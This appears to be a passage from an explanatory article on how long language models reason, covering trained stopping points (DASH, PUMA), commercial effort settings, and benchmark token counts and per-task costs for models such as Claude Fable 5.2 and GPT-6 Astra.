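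DASH improved average accuracy by only half a point for this model, and by 1.5 and 4.1 points for two others. It changed behaviour more clearly. In correct chains, the model noticed and resolved a contradiction 0.92 times on average, compared with 0.47 under GRPO, and abandoned approaches less often. DASH therefore seems to have kept the kind of checking that finds errors, though it did not shorten the reasoning.

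Min and colleagues also trained a model to stop where PUMA would have stopped it. After training with GRPO, the 7B DeepSeek model used 34.9% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy on three tests rose from 63.0% to 67.0%. A version trained on stopping points at fixed intervals used 37.4% fewer tokens and scored 63.2%. This suggests that where a chain stops matters more than its length, but most of the difference in accuracy comes from three problems on AIME 2024.

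### Effort settings and what long reasoning costs

Users of commercial models usually control reasoning through an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Raschka describes these settings as modes that developers build into a single model. The user chooses one before the model starts reasoning, so the setting can't adjust to how difficult the question turns out to be or to what happens in a particular chain.

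Guan and colleagues calculated how much this limits the possible savings. Even a program that knew every result would need 71.4% of the tokens to match full accuracy if it could only choose between full reasoning and none for each question. Choosing the best token limit for each question would take 35.0%, more than twice the 14.2% needed when the program can choose a stopping point for each chain.

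Lower effort can also remove exploration, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B in the four-in-a-row study. But the benefit of more effort may shrink near the top of the range. Artificial Analysis, which tests commercial models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 on its Intelligence Index at the "max" setting and 55 at "xhigh", one level lower. On another version of the index, the company lists a cost of $0.82 per task at "low", with costs varying by up to four times between settings.

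The strongest models now write very long outputs. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index with a score of 65. It wrote 275 million output tokens over the index's nine tests, almost four times the median for competing models, according to Artificial Analysis's measurements in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026). A task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average.

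Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 57 at maximum effort, used 54 million output tokens and cost $6.24 per task. Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher, but used about five times as many tokens and cost about four times as much. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis often revises its index. It also can't show what the extra tokens contributed, since the models differ in many other ways.

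More tokens don't always mean better results. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of coding agents at about 60% of the cost, while using fewer tokens than any other agent.

Falling prices per token have not necessarily made tasks cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored input by 75%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* then announced a price of $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.2 used 275 million output tokens in testing, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 110 million and a cost of $10.85 per task. Part of the increase in tokens may come from changes to the tests.

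Because reasoning costs money, a model should stop at a lower confidence than it would if reasoning were free. At Fable 5.2's price, another 10,000 tokens cost 40 cents. With the repair and spoiling rates used above, they raise the chance of a right answer by 4.4 percentage points when the model is 80% confident, which is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than about $9. At 93% confidence, the gain is only 0.24 points, so a right answer would have to be worth more than about $167. Above 93.75%, the extra tokens would lower the chance of a right answer, so they would not be worthwhile even if they were free.
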